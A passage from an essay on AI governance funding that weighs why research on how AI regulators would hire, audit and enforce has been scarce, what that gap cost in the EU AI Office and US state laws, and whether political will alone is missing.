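Money was not the constraint either. Five full-time researchers at $200,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost $1 million a year, about 0.3% of the $351 million Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. A funder could therefore have paid for them without cancelling any fellowships.

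The case for crowding out is stronger when it comes to people. Few people understand AI, administrative law and how government agencies behave, and research competes with government placement for them. Buchanan and Khan left CSET for the White House, where they worked on export controls. Alstott spent much of 2023 on testimony, a licensing proposal and drafts for the White House. None of them was free in those months to study whether the Commerce Department could enforce the chip rules. Their time in government may make them better at such research if they return to it.

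Urgency may also have limited how long projects could last. New grantees under the request for proposals normally get a year or two of funding, which is enough for a report on licensing. Following a new regulator through its first hires, first dispute with a company and first loss in court would take about five years. CSET's 2021 renewal lasted three years, so longer grants were possible, but they went to a general institution.

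Several other explanations fit the early gap better, including the funder's contacts. Eight of the 22 governance grants went to organisations that work on security and foreign policy, and Open Philanthropy drew on Danzig and Matheny, who came from that field, in choosing them. Nothing in the list suggests similar links to people who had run a financial, drug or aviation regulator.

Doubt about whether regulation would help at all probably mattered too. In principle, that doubt is a reason to study regulation before supporting it, but a funder may worry that a good blueprint makes premature regulation more likely. Winter and Bullock discuss the same worry about government capacity, that regulators who have new tools will look for reasons to use them. They answer that elected officials should oversee the agencies more closely, but don't promise that this would always work.

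A shortage of scholars is plausible, because the same names recur in the literature. Clark and Hadfield wrote both versions of their proposal, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI led the 2023 proposal and co-wrote *From Principles to Rules*. The request for proposals gives preference to applicants with a track record at an established institution, which is sensible but makes it hard for a new field to start. Academic incentives also discourage this research, since a law journal will publish a proposal for a new agency, but a staffing plan for an agency that doesn't exist has few readers and no obvious journal. I have put these explanations last because nobody seems to have measured them.

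Some people may have thought it was too early for this research. Stix and Maas considered the view that AI or politics will change so much that present policy research will be useless. They thought few people held this view strongly and that policy research probably lasts longer than its critics assume. The record since 2017 mostly supports them. Congress is still weighing Tutt's options of disclosure, standards and approval before sale, while the numerical thresholds proposed in 2023 and 2024 became outdated within months or a few years. Research on how agencies hire, inspect and defend themselves in court should last even longer than Tutt's options, because it is mainly about agencies rather than AI.

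### What the gap has cost

The European AI Office is the best place to look for harm, because it has legal powers and the American centre does not. The European Commission, which includes the Office, has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models since August 2026. In March, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reported that two of the Office's six units, compliance and safety, shared responsibility for AI agents without a clear division of work. It also expressed doubt that the Office had enough expertise, especially compared with specialised private organisations. In 2025, Transformer reported that the safety unit was struggling to hire.

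Better research would have helped with only part of this. Winter and Bullock blame slow recruitment and political pressure to balance staff nationalities, and European governments did not need a study to know about either. Research could have helped more with the choice to regulate models instead of companies. The Act gives the Office much discretion over which models count as risky, but only a new law can change the focus on models. Ball's detailed case for regulating companies came out in 2025, after the Act was in force. If someone had made that case well in 2021, when the Commission proposed the law, the drafters might at least have left the choice open.

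Other jurisdictions have a similar gap between testing and enforcement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that eleven jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or a similar body. These institutes could test models, but none had enforcement powers or the job of monitoring breaches of AI bans. Of 31 bodies created specifically for AI, four had enforcement powers, and one of those existed only in a bill.

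The separation between testing institutes and regulators may be deliberate, because companies are probably more willing to hand an unreleased model to a tester who can't punish them. But a regulator that has to wait for an institute's informal advice could be slow in an emergency, and there seems to be little research on how institutes could pass findings to regulators without losing companies' cooperation.

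The American centre's weakness has less to do with research, because neither the administrations nor Congress gave it much money. Its $10 million a year would not quite cover the hypothetical auditor described above, even if the centre did nothing else. The clearest American harm from the lack of research is in the wording of state laws. Three states copied the same definition of a safety incident, which arguably does not cover the Hugging Face break-in. A few months of testing the definition against made-up incidents might have caught that, for less than the cost of one fellow.

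### Is only political will missing?

Many advocates would say more research isn't needed, because the useful measures are already known and companies and governments haven't adopted them. They would list outside audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better security for model weights.

There is good evidence of agreement on the principles. *Frontier AI Regulation* cites a survey of 51 experts. In it, 98% agreed that the leading AI companies should have outsiders audit and attack their models to find flaws, and 87% wanted outside audits of the companies' governance. Winter and Bullock observed in April 2026 that almost nobody publicly opposed more testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for a larger role for the American centre, and President Trump's AI plan had a section on evaluations. Yet people in Washington treated a Senate bill to create a federal testing regime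 as a gesture with no serious chance of passing. In 2023 Congress passed only 27 bills that became law.

Britain is the strongest example on this side. Its government had a working team within months of deciding it wanted a testing body, though nobody had first published a theory of how such an institute should work. Under both Sunak and his successor, Keir Starmer, officials counted the recruitment of researchers from leading AI companies as a measure of the institute's success. Advocates also argue that adopting the known measures is the best way to learn whether they are enough, because incident reports and audits produce evidence that prior study cannot.

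The argument is convincing on whether to act but weaker on what a regulator would do from its first day. The British institute tests models that companies choose to share, so it has never had to defend a refusal in court or decide which weekly update needs a new audit. Incident reports produce evidence only if someone competent reads them, and Moran's incident reporting bill doesn't settle who would do so. The 98% who wanted audits were not asked who should pay the auditors, and the September accord let companies choose their own auditors.

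Political will and design also affect each other. Some legislators who might support a regulator will oppose one whose cost and powers are unclear, and opponents can use every unanswered question in the table at the start of this section against it. The auditor's cost, for example, depends on a definition that could change its staff from 12 people to 142. A sponsor who can't say which figure is right will find it harder to win the Republican votes that any AI law needs before 2029.
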